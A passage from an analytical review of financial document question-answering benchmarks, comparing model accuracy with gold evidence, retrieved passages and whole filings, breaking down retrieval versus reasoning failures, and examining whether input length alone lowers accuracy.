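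Irrelevant passages seem to have mattered less than missing ones. Among four runs with similar recall (44.7% to 48.2%), GPT-4o scored 24.0 and 27.0 in the two runs with three passages, and 25.7 and 23.0 in the two with ten. The additional passages made no consistent difference, although a whole filing contains far more than ten.

### Giving the model the whole filing

Zhao and colleagues also gave the entire document, without retrieval, to models that could take in more than 100,000 tokens. Most of the filings should have fitted. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), a technical report on a model for long documents, gives the average testmini input as 20,100 tokens. EvalScope gives it as about 68,800 characters, so a token corresponds to roughly 3.4 characters. At that ratio, an average complex long filing would have about 51,000 tokens, but the longest would have almost 300,000, too many for a window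 of 128,000.

These are the chain-of-thought results for eight of the twelve models:

| Model | Ten retrieved passages | Whole filing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.0 | 37.3 | +7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 40.3 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31.7 | 34.3 | +2.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.3 | 34.7 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 39.7 | 38.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.3 | 26.3 | −3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3 | 9.0 | −5.3 |
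| Mistral Nemo | 16.7 | 4.7 | −12.0 |

The researchers conclude that models with large context windows can handle whole filings without doing significantly worse than they do with retrieval. This holds for the stronger models in the table, but Mistral Nemo lost nearly three quarters of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B more than a third, so these small models evidently could not make full use of their large context windows.

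GPT-4o scored 40.3 when given the whole filing, only 1.7 points (5 of 300 questions) lower than when given just the gold evidence. This is evidence that tests on short passages don't greatly overstate accuracy, at least for difficult questions that the model usually gets wrong with either input.

### What went wrong for GPT-3.5

Zhao and colleagues also took 100 complex long questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered incorrectly and assigned each failure to a cause:

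| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Retrieval did not find the right evidence | 39 |
| Calculation error after correct reasoning | 28 |
| Misreading of a table | 16 |
| Input longer than the context window | 8 |
| Other | 9 |

Retrieval had particular trouble when a question did not mention the values needed for an intermediate step, as in the Calder example.

The 39 retrieval failures can be consistent with GPT-4o's small gain from gold evidence, because a model may still answer incorrectly when given the missing evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 85% of the complex long questions with chain-of-thought. If retrieval caused 39% of those failures, it affected about a third of all the complex long questions. If the model had solved one in five of the affected questions with the right evidence, its score would have risen by only 6 or 7 points, much like GPT-4o's.

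Having GPT-3.5 Turbo write programs raised its score on this set from 15.0 to 28.7, which is consistent with the 28 calculation errors. But the error breakdown is a poor guide to current models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was already the weakest proprietary model in the study, and newer models make fewer arithmetic mistakes and have larger context windows.

### Later scores on all four sets together

Later papers often report a single DocMath score in the 60s, which usually covers all four sets. EvalScope's standard configuration, for instance, runs all 800 testmini questions and has another language model judge the answers. The appropriate baseline for these scores is GPT-4o's 2024 average over the same 800 questions, which was 62.4 with chain-of-thought. Comparing them with GPT-4o's 36.7 would exaggerate the progress since then.

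One example is the scores of 65 to 68 for QwenLong-L1, a family of models that Wan and colleagues at Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They trained the models on three quarters of the questions in each of the four sets and tested them on the remaining 200, only 75 of which came from the complex long set. An answer counted as correct if it matched the key exactly or if DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged it equivalent. Because QwenLong-L1 was trained on the same kinds of question, its scores are not zero-shot in the sense used here.

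Models without this training did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.5, OpenAI's o3-mini 66.5 and DeepSeek-R1 66.0. With 200 questions, the margin of error for each score is between 6 and 7 points, so the test cannot rank these models or show that any of them is better than GPT-4o.

*QwenLong-L1.5* has results on all 800 questions. It uses a similar marking rule, except that the exact match only requires the key's answer to appear somewhere in the output. It also reports scores on CorpusQA, which tests reasoning over evidence spread across a large collection of documents:

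| Model | DocMath, all four sets | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.6 | 81.6 |
| QwenLong-L1.5 | 66.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 63.9 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 63.4 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 59.0 | 49.4 |

The models' scores are close together on DocMath. GPT-5 leads the small Qwen3-4B-Thinking by 32 points on CorpusQA but by less than 9 points here. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model than GPT-5, scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores may be close because unclear questions and marking errors limit how high any model can score. The reviewers rated the answer key highly, which suggests that this limit is not very low, but they saw only 200 of the 4,000 questions. The questions the models get wrong may also just be hard for all of them.

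A combined score is also a poor measure of performance on whole filings. GPT-5's 67.6% corresponds to 541 correct answers out of 800. If it matched GPT-4o's score on each of the three sets of excerpts, it answered 152 of the 300 complex long questions correctly, or 51%. If it answered 90% of the excerpt questions correctly, it answered only 91 of the complex long questions correctly, or 30%. We therefore can't tell from the total whether there has been considerable progress on filings since 2024 or none at all.

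The public questions have also been used for training. *QwenLong-L1.5* lists the older QwenLong-L1 at 64.8 on all 800 questions, apparently including the 600 that model was trained on. The score is no higher than those of similar models, so QwenLong-L1 does not seem to have memorised much. Other developers may have trained on the same questions without reporting it.

Small models remain much weaker when they do not reason at length before answering. *Beyond Teacher Likelihood* (2026) tests Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with such reasoning switched off, and they scored 43.6 and 45.9 on DocMath. After they were trained to imitate a stronger model's word choices, their best scores across several variants of the method were 51.9 and 55.5. These results also combine all four sets.

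### Later scores on the complex long set

Two more recent papers report the complex long set separately, which allows a more direct comparison with 2024:

| Source | System | Complex long score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, chain-of-thought, retrieved passages | 36.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, chain-of-thought, whole filing | 40.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, program-of-thought, retrieved passages | 44.0 |
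| *Synthetic Data-Driven Prompt Tuning* | GPT-4o, refined prompt, no retrieval | 42.7 |
| *MoCA-Agent* | Agent using Qwen3.6-27B | 50.7 |

Better instructions alone made little difference on long documents. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data-Driven Prompt Tuning for Financial QA over Tables and Documents*, had a language model write practice questions of increasing difficulty and revise the prompt whenever it led to a wrong answer. The final prompt contained detailed steps, such as restating the question and identifying every relevant row. With this prompt, GPT-4o scored 83.0 on the complex short set, compared with 76.5 using chain-of-thought in 2024. On the complex long set, it scored 42.7 without retrieval, 2.4 points above its earlier score when given whole filings.

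The overall improvement in that paper is also smaller than it appears. Yu and colleagues report an average of 69.5 for GPT-4o, 5.1 points above the best average from 2024. However, they weighted the four sets equally, whereas the 2024 averages weight each set by its number of questions. If their result is also weighted by number of questions, it falls to 66.6 and the lead to 2.2 points.

*MoCA-Agent* (Abdallah, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that achieved the highest score in the table. The agent breaks a question into up to ten small claims, such as a figure from a table, a formula or a unit. Four copies of a language model, each given different instructions, then bet for or against each claim. The agent rejects claims with too little support, writes a program from the rest and checks the result for common mistakes, such as a percentage that is 100 times too large. Using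 the open model Qwen3.6-27B, it correctly answered 70.0% of the simple long questions and 50.7% of the complex long ones. It makes six to ten model calls per question and costs about five times as much as having the model write a single program.

The same paper lists other models' scores on the complex long set: 42.3 for DeepSeek-V3, 39.3 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 38.7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 35.0 for o3-mini. On these figures, models trained to reason at length had no advantage over GPT-4o. But the comparison may not be reliable. Abdallah and colleagues credit the scores to papers from 2024, although GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 came out in 2025, so it is unclear how much of each filing the models received. Qwen2.5-72B also scored 14.7, less than half the score of the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, which suggests a technical fault.

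The 50.7% is well below the experts' 76% but clearly improves on the 2024 results. The researchers credit the agent's design rather than the underlying model, but how much the design contributed is uncertain because they tested the contribution of its parts only on FinQA and MultiHiertt. On the complex long set, the same agent scored 45.7% with Gemma 4 31B and 42.0% with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, so the choice of model accounts for at least part of the result.

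## The same questions asked of the whole filing

Premise 3 holds that models lose accuracy when they must do the work that short passages remove. The most direct test is to keep the questions fixed and change only the text the model receives. This change made little difference in DocMath-Eval, where GPT-4o scored only 5.3 points higher with gold evidence than with retrieved passages. Models from 2023 lost much more accuracy in DocFinQA and FinanceBench, but the amount depended heavily on how the researchers supplied the filing.

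### How DocFinQA restores the filings

FinQA labels each excerpt with the company's stock ticker, the year and the page. Reddy and colleagues used these labels to find the matching filings in the SEC's database. Using whole filings instead of excerpts lengthened the average context from 687 words to 123,453. They lost 660 of FinQA's 8,281 questions, some because of problems in collecting the filings and others because a language model failed to turn FinQA's solution into a correct Python program. This left 7,621 questions in the first version of their paper, from January 2024. The published version has 7,437.

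The researchers converted each filing to a PDF and extracted the text and tables with software designed for financial documents. Models given the filing's raw web code instead scored close to zero.

To find the gold passage, the researchers compared FinQA's excerpt with each of the filing's overlapping pieces and chose the piece that shared the most four-word sequences with it. As a check, they tested GPT-3.5 with each version of the evidence, and its scores were almost the same (67.5% and 67.3%). The paper also reports these two figures as GPT-3.5's scores with one and three solved examples, so one of the labels may be wrong.

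### Results with retrieval

In the main experiment, the model received the top-ranked pieces of the filing and wrote a program to answer the question. It also saw one or three solved examples, so these scores are not zero-shot. The table shows each model's best result with the gold passage and with retrieval:

| Model | Gold passage, development questions | Retrieval, development questions | Retrieval, test questions |
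|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.5 | 40.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on DocFinQA | 69.7 | 35.3 | 36.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.8 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 39.0 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.4 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| MPT 30B | 31.0 | 16.8 | 18.1 |

GPT-3.5 lost about 27 points on the development questions and MPT 30B only 14, but the losses were proportionally similar. With retrieval, every model in the table got 51% to 60% as many questions right as it did with the gold passage. The best search system put the gold passage among its top three pieces for 55% of the test questions, so accuracy fell roughly in line with how often the search failed.

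A calculation supports this explanation. If GPT-3.5 had answered 67.5% of questions correctly when the search succeeded and none when it failed, it would have scored about 37% on the test questions, but it scored 42.6%. The extra 5 or 6 points could come from questions where a neighbouring piece contained part of the gold passage, or where the filing gave the same figures on another page.

### GPT-4 with whole filings

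Reddy and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 400 questions. Half concerned filings of fewer than 100,000 tokens, which fitted into its context window, and GPT-4 answered 46.5% of those questions correctly when given the whole filing. The other half concerned longer filings, which the researchers gave it 100,000 tokens at a time. It answered 23.0% of these correctly when it summarised the relevant information in each part before answering, and 20.0% when it drafted a program and revised it after each part.

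GPT-4 did better with retrieval, scoring 51.5% on all 400 questions. The published version of the paper gives GPT-4's retrieval score on the long filings as 47.5%. If this covers the same 200 questions, GPT-4 must have scored 55.5% with retrieval on the shorter filings. Reading the whole filing instead of retrieved pieces would then have lowered its score by 9 points when the filing fitted in its context window and by at least 24 when it did not. Models with windows of a million tokens can read most filings in one go, so the larger loss matters little for them.

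The first version of the paper also makes a stronger claim in the caption of its opening figure, that GPT-4 makes "nearly twice as many errors" on DocFinQA as on FinQA. The paper's tables contain no GPT-4 score on FinQA's excerpts, so readers cannot calculate the ratio from them. Another paper's GPT-4 score on FinQA, the 69.4% mentioned earlier, implies an error rate of 30.6%. GPT-4's error rate on the 400 DocFinQA questions was 48.5% with retrieval and 65.2% without it, which would be 1.6 and 2.1 times as high.

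The claim fits GPT-3.5 better, since its error rate on the development questions rose 1.8-fold, from 32.5% to 59.3%. Reddy and colleagues removed the claim from the caption in the published version.

### FinanceBench

FinQA supplies a single page with each question, whereas the creators of FinanceBench designed it to include the search for evidence. In November 2023, Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, in *FINANCEBENCH*, introduced 10,231 questions about 40 US companies, of three types:

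- 7,983 "metrics-generated" questions, which the researchers built from templates and figures in the main financial statements. One asks for PepsiCo's depreciation and amortisation as a percentage of revenue.
- 1,323 "novel generated" questions, which people with finance experience wrote about a particular company and report.
- 925 "domain-relevant" questions, which apply 25 standard questions to different companies, such as whether the company paid a dividend in the last year.

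The researchers tested models on 150 questions, 50 of each type. Calculation therefore has a smaller share in the sample than in the full set, because metrics questions make up a third of the sample and 78% of the full set. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports that the sample's 84 documents average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens.

Members of the research team marked every answer by hand. These are the results for GPT-4-Turbo:

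| What the model received | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 14 (9%) | 5 | 126 |
| Passages retrieved from all 360 filings | 29 (19%) | 20 | 101 |
| Passages retrieved from the right filing | 75 (50%) | 17 | 58 |
| Whole filing | 118 (79%) | 26 | 6 |
| Gold pages | 128 (85%) | 22 | 0 |

The counts for the question alone add up to 145 instead of 150, so at least one is wrong. Islam and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval failed on 81% of the questions, but that figure is only for searches through all 360 filings. When given the whole filing, the model got 10 fewer questions right than when given the gold pages, so the gold-page score overstates its accuracy on whole filings by about 7 points. Claude 2 did nearly as well with whole filings, at 76%.

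In the whole-filing tests, the researchers cut filings that were too long to their first 95,000 to 100,000 tokens, reasoning that nearly all the questions concern the earlier parts. This probably affected many of the filings, given their average length. GPT-4-Turbo scored 78% or 79% when the question came after the filing but only 25% when it came before. With the gold pages, it scored 85% with the question last and 89% with the question first. Testing on the gold pages therefore overstates whole-filing performance by about 7 points with the question last and 64 points with it first.

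The marking method can also affect scores. The 44.8% whole-document result in *FinSAgent*, described earlier, also comes from FinanceBench questions. That score is more likely to be low because of the stricter standard, which counts only fully correct answers, than because models have declined since GPT-4-Turbo.

### Dividing the loss between finding and using evidence

A score with gold evidence makes it possible to split a model's failures into two parts:

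loss from finding = accuracy (gold evidence) − accuracy (working conditions)

loss from using = 100% − accuracy (gold evidence)

The loss from finding is the overstatement defined at the start. The loss from using covers everything that can still go wrong once the model has the right page, such as choosing the wrong row, not knowing a formula or making an arithmetic mistake. It also includes errors in the answer key.

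GPT-4-Turbo's results on FinanceBench allow a finer division. When it searched all 360 filings, it failed on 121 of the 150 questions:

| Change in what the model receives | Failures removed | Likely source of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Search only the right filing | 46 | Choosing the filing |
| Supply the gold pages | 53 | Finding the passage |
| None (failures that remain) | 22 | Using the evidence |

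Thus 99 failures, or 66 percentage points, came from not finding the evidence, and 22, or about 15 points, came from not using it correctly. These are net figures, because a model may also get a few questions wrong after receiving better evidence. The refusals support this division. GPT-4-Turbo declined to answer 101 questions when it had to search all the filings and none when it had the gold pages, which suggests that it often refused because the evidence was missing. Llama 2 refused only 17 questions in the same search and answered 104 incorrectly, so its failed searches more often led to wrong numbers.

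Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, examined the search itself on the same 150 questions. A search can return the wrong filing, the wrong page of the right filing, or the wrong passage on the right page. They measured how often the top five pieces included the right filing, and what share of the gold pages those pieces came from:

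| Search method | Right filing | Gold pages |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings alone | 88% | 34% |
| Best combination of standard methods | 93% | 46% |
| Page ranker trained on FinanceBench | 95% | 55% |
| Embeddings, with the right filing supplied | 100% | 60% |

Most of the difficulty now lies in finding the right page rather than choosing the filing. A filing contains many tables and sections that look alike, so even a search confined to the right document missed 40% of the gold pages. The trained ranker found 81% of the pages for metrics questions, probably because financial statements have a predictable structure, but only 10% for the 14 questions about earnings documents.

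The researchers measured how closely the best retrieved piece matched the gold passage on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.42 when the search covered the right filing and 0.59 when it covered only the gold pages. The measure is rough because a piece that contains the whole passage can still score below 1 if it is longer than the passage.

Kobeissi and Langlais then tested a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on the 50 metrics questions. It got 12% right with the best standard search, 26% with a search of the right filing and 34% with a search of the gold pages. It lost 22 points through failures to find the evidence and up to 66 through failures to use it, almost the reverse of GPT-4-Turbo's results. Better search would therefore help this model much less than a stronger one.

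Searching across many companies is also difficult because annual reports follow standard templates and their tables often differ only in the numbers. The system in *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (Choe, Kim and Jung, 2025) therefore matches the question to summaries of the filings' cover pages before it looks for passages. On 1,389 questions and a collection of 145,897 filings, GPT-4o scored 42.4% with this system, 29.2% with an ordinary embedding search and 65.9% when given the pages containing the evidence. The system reduced the loss from failing to find the evidence from about 37 points to 24, but GPT-4o still lost 34 points from failing to use the evidence correctly.

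The same approach works for agents. *XL-DocBench* (2026) compares how often an agent finds the required pages with how often it answers correctly. An agent that usually finds the pages but answers incorrectly has trouble using evidence, so better search is unlikely to help it much.

### Smaller losses in current models

The most recent comparison includes models from 2026. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, tested nine models on 1,452 questions about charts, tables and pages with complex layouts. The documents include financial reports, research papers, government documents and manuals, and the models received them as page images. The scores give half credit for partly correct answers:

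| Model | Question only | Gold pages | Three retrieved pages | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 lost less than 3 points when given the whole document instead of the gold pages, and GPT-6 Astra lost about 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, lost 18. The strongest models also did better with the whole document than with three retrieved pages, while the weaker ones did worse. However, in the whole-document tests, the models read documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined the results.

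These averages understate the loss on long documents. The chart questions, which make up a third of the full dataset, use single-page documents, so the gold page is the whole document. If chart questions are also a third of the test set, the loss on the remaining questions is about one and a half times as large, or about 4 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 7 for GPT-6 Astra and 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The best models now have more trouble using the evidence than finding it. Claude Opus 5.5 still lost 18 points when given the gold pages, and tables from financial reports were among the hardest material. Adding human transcriptions of the tables to the gold pages raised accuracy on table questions by 13 to 14 points, so much of this loss seems to come from misreading tables in images. A model that receives tables as text, as in DocFinQA, would not have this problem.

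### When the question is at fault

Each FinQA question comes with a single page, and its wording can leave out details that the page makes obvious. DocFinQA asks the same question of the full filing, where it may have several reasonable answers, a weakness that better search cannot fix.

One DocFinQA question about Kellogg's 2006 report is "What was the average cash flow from 2004 to 2006?" The expected answer is $892.3 million, the average of $957.4 million, $769.1 million and $950.4 million. But a cash flow statement normally has separate totals for operations, investment and financing, and companies often report their own measures too. A model that averages the cash flow from operations gets no credit, even though that is a reasonable reading of the question. By contrast, a question about the five-year return on Citi's common stock to the end of 2017 is specific enough to remain clear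 when asked of the full filing.

Two groups had to rewrite FinQA's questions before using them to search across companies. Choe and colleagues had GPT-4o add the company and period, so that "what are the total operating expenses for 2016?" became a question about Lockheed Martin. For *T²-RAGBench*, Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025) asked financial experts whether questions from FinQA and two similar tests had exactly one correct answer without the passage. The experts judged that only 11.8% did, which rose to 93% after a language model added details such as the company and year. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026) gives lower figures for the same benchmark, 7.3% before rewriting and 83.9% after, with less agreement between the experts.

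These percentages greatly exaggerate the problem for DocFinQA, because a model given Lockheed Martin's filing already has the company's name and usually the year. Questions can still be ambiguous within the filing, as in the Calder example, where a margin could be the whole company's or a division's, but neither group measured how often this happens.

Even with clearer questions, models still lose accuracy when they have to find the evidence themselves. Strich and colleagues report that Llama 3.3-70B scored 76.2% on the rewritten FinQA questions when given the right excerpt, but at most 47.2% when it had to search a collection of excerpts. That collection covers thousands of pages from different companies, so the 29-point gap does not show how much clearer questions would reduce the loss on DocFinQA.

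In DocFinQA, the loss from having to find the passage includes any loss from ambiguity, because a question that is clear on the gold page can become ambiguous in the full filing. Ambiguity would have to be widespread to account for most of GPT-3.5's 27-point loss. Suppose the model chooses the answer key's reading of an ambiguous question half the time and otherwise calculates as well as it does from the gold passage. If 10% of the questions were ambiguous in the full filing, accuracy would fall by about 3 points. About 40% would have to be ambiguous to explain half of the loss.

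FinanceBench is less exposed to this problem because its metrics questions name the company and year, and often the financial statement to use. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that some answers are open to dispute, but their markers accepted valid answers that differed from the key. The 7-point loss with whole filings is therefore less likely to come from unclear questions than the loss in DocFinQA, although the FinanceBench loss also reflects easier questions.

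## Whether length alone lowers accuracy

If length alone lowers accuracy, a model will do worse with a whole filing even when it finds every figure, and better search won't fix this. To test this, researchers add unrelated text to a problem that a model can solve.

### True-or-false questions with padding

An early experiment, *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024), tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on simple true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. For example, one question gives the facts that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, then asks whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. The researchers expanded each fact into a paragraph and added irrelevant text (padding) to lengthen the input from about 250 tokens to 3,000. The models' average accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.68.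 Guessing would score about 0.5, so they lost more than half of their advantage over chance.

Most models did better when the two paragraphs of evidence were next to each other, and often best when both came at the end of the input. Accuracy fell steeply when padding separated them, and evidence in a filing is usually separated. Some models also did worse when the evidence was in the middle of the input. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports the same weakness in a later model, though it was less pronounced on easier tasks.

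Levy and colleagues tested five models, all now obsolete. Padding the input with extracts from books usually lowered accuracy more than padding it with similar questions, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Even repeating the two key paragraphs until they filled the input lowered accuracy, though less for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the loss came from models not following instructions. With longer inputs, they more often answered neither "true" nor "false", or gave their answer before the reasoning that should have led to it.

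### Essays, blank space and masked text

A model that fails on a padded problem may have missed the evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, therefore checked whether models could find it. They used school arithmetic problems, multiple-choice questions, short programming tasks and an exercise in adding three numbers from a list of 50. They split each problem into evidence, such as the facts of an arithmetic problem, and a question. They put the evidence first, then up to 30,000 tokens of padding, then the question. In a separate run, they told the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

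They made the padding less distracting in three steps:

1. Essays by the investor Paul Graham, which are ordinary readable text.
2. Blank space, which contains nothing to read. In one version it came between the evidence and the question, and in another it came before both.
3. Masked tokens. The software stops the model from reading the padding but still counts its positions, so the question remains 30,000 positions away from the evidence.

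The table shows how many percentage points two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind:

| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays | Blank space between | Blank space before | Masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, arithmetic | 87.8 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 63.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, programming | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
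| Llama, adding three numbers | 96.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 70.6 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 54.1 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, adding three numbers | 68.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |

Llama's multiple-choice results are the clearest sign that longer inputs can lower accuracy even when a model can find the evidence. Llama recited 97% of the problems perfectly both without padding and with 30,000 tokens of essays, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. In some other cases, recitation got worse too. Mistral's rate of perfect recitation on the multiple-choice questions fell from 97.4% to 68.5%, although a single wrong word counted as a failure. The recitation check also shows only that a model could find the evidence when told to copy it, not that it did so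 while solving the problem.

The arithmetic results call for some caution because the evidence included worked reasoning steps as well as the facts, so the model had less to work out than in an ordinary school problem. Du and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. Mistral's arithmetic score without padding varied from 64.2 to 70.6 between the runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

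### Whether blank and masked tokens are a fair test

Training rarely if ever includes thousands of blank tokens or a gap of 30,000 positions, so such inputs might lower accuracy because they are unfamiliar rather than because they are long. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on small models with a simple memory task. The input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code at the end. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, such as random words, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 96% to 99% right. When Liu masked the same filler, it got 48% to 54% right.

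Blank space was also a poor stand-in for ordinary text. Liu gave the same model multiple-choice questions with about 4,000 tokens of padding:

| Padding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) likewise found that the type of padding matters. In its Korean spelling test, length did not lower every model's accuracy, but some models did considerably worse when the padding was in English.

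These results weaken the evidence from blank and masked tokens, but they don't explain the losses with essays, which are ordinary text. Adding 30,000 tokens of essays lowered the scores of both of Du and colleagues' small models by at least 12 points on every task. Liu's multiple-choice test with neutral text stopped at about 4,000 tokens, and recalling a code is much easier than solving a problem. However, essays can distract a model as well as lengthen its input, so they can't isolate the effect of length either. Long irrelevant text clearly harms small models, but it is still uncertain how much of the harm comes from length itself.

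### Smaller losses in larger models

Du and colleagues also gave three proprietary models problems with blank space between the evidence and the question. These are the changes in percentage points with 30,000 tokens of it:

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Programming | Adding three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
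| Claude | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 | −4.8 |

Most of the losses are much smaller than those of the open models. Gemini even did better on arithmetic with padding than without it, gaining 7.7 points at 7,500 tokens, 8.6 at 15,000 and 6.2 at 30,000. The paper's text reports the 8.6-point gain at 30,000 tokens, which contradicts its table.

The Claude results have more serious defects. The table labels the model Claude 3.5, while the text calls it Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's rows for programming and addition are identical at every length. The addition row is probably the mistaken copy, because its starting score of 90.2% corresponds to 148 of the 164 programming problems, whereas every other model's addition score is a whole number. On multiple choice, Claude falls 67.6 points to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably refusing to answer or using the wrong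 format.

Du and colleagues did not measure recitation for the proprietary models, partly because these models sometimes refused to recite long inputs. Only the recitation results from the two small open models therefore support the phrase "despite perfect retrieval" in the paper's title.

A newer experiment used models that reason at length before answering. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front of each of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems:

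| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after the plays | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after the plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |

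Every model lost accuracy, although Gemini's 2.5-point drop could be due to chance. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini scored 89.6% both with and without Shakespeare's plays, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Replacing the plays with mathematical proofs made almost no difference to the two models tested this way.

The models seem to have checked their work less when irrelevant text was added as padding. On a set of easier mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B reached its first candidate answer after 574 tokens without padding and 516 with it. Its total reasoning shrank much more, from 4,689 tokens to 2,545. In repeated runs, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy mostly on medium and hard problems. Calculating a percentage change between two clearly labelled figures is more like the easy problems, so irrelevant text may reduce accuracy only slightly on simple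 questions about filings.

Neither experiment includes the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is Sourati and colleagues' comparison, in which Claude Opus 5.5 lost less than 3 points when it received whole documents instead of the gold pages. That loss includes any harm from length, though many of those documents were short.

### Reciting the evidence and starting again

If long inputs lower accuracy, a model may do better by copying out what it needs and discarding the rest. Du and colleagues tested this by asking the model to recite the relevant evidence, then giving it a new prompt that contained only the recited evidence and the question.

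Adding a copying step to shorten the input raised Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score without padding, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so some of the 31-point gain may come from the copying itself rather than the shorter input. GPT-4o gained less on two sets of questions about collections of documents. Its largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% with 32,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens, it gained 2.2 points on one set and nothing on the other.

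Rodionov and colleagues provide further evidence that removing irrelevant text helps. They took Gemma 4 31B's reasoning from the runs with Shakespeare and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the input and to 71.8% without them, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B recovered less, reaching 69.3% without the plays, compared with 74.5% on the problems alone.

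The remedy depends on the model copying all the evidence it needs. Du and colleagues note that open models that failed to copy the right evidence from document collections did worse than when they answered directly. In the Calder example, a model that copied the income row but left out the heading "in thousands of dollars" could no longer convert the units correctly. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) found a related problem with retrieval. On questions that required facts from several passages, five open models did better with the full text than with retrieved passages.

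*Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) tested how input length affects investment judgements. Liu and Liu inserted a risk disclosure, such as the size of a legal settlement, into filings from twelve US companies and added unrelated text to lengthen the inputs, up to 128,000 tokens. In a 2,000-token filing, the disclosure raised their main model's estimated probability of selling the shares by 3.2 percentage points. By 32,000 tokens, they could no longer distinguish its effect from that of neutral text, although the model could still state the disclosed facts for all twelve companies at 128,000 tokens. Keeping the filing and repeating the important facts just before the question may be safer.

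Repeating the disclosure word for word near the end did little to increase its effect. A structured list of its main facts, placed immediately before the decision, raised the disclosure's effect to 8.5 points even at 128,000 tokens. But this is more than twice the effect in the short filing, so the list may have led the model to give the risk too much weight. An investment judgement also has no single correct answer, so the experiment does not show whether such a list would help a model calculate a ratio more accurately.

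### Figures that resemble the answer

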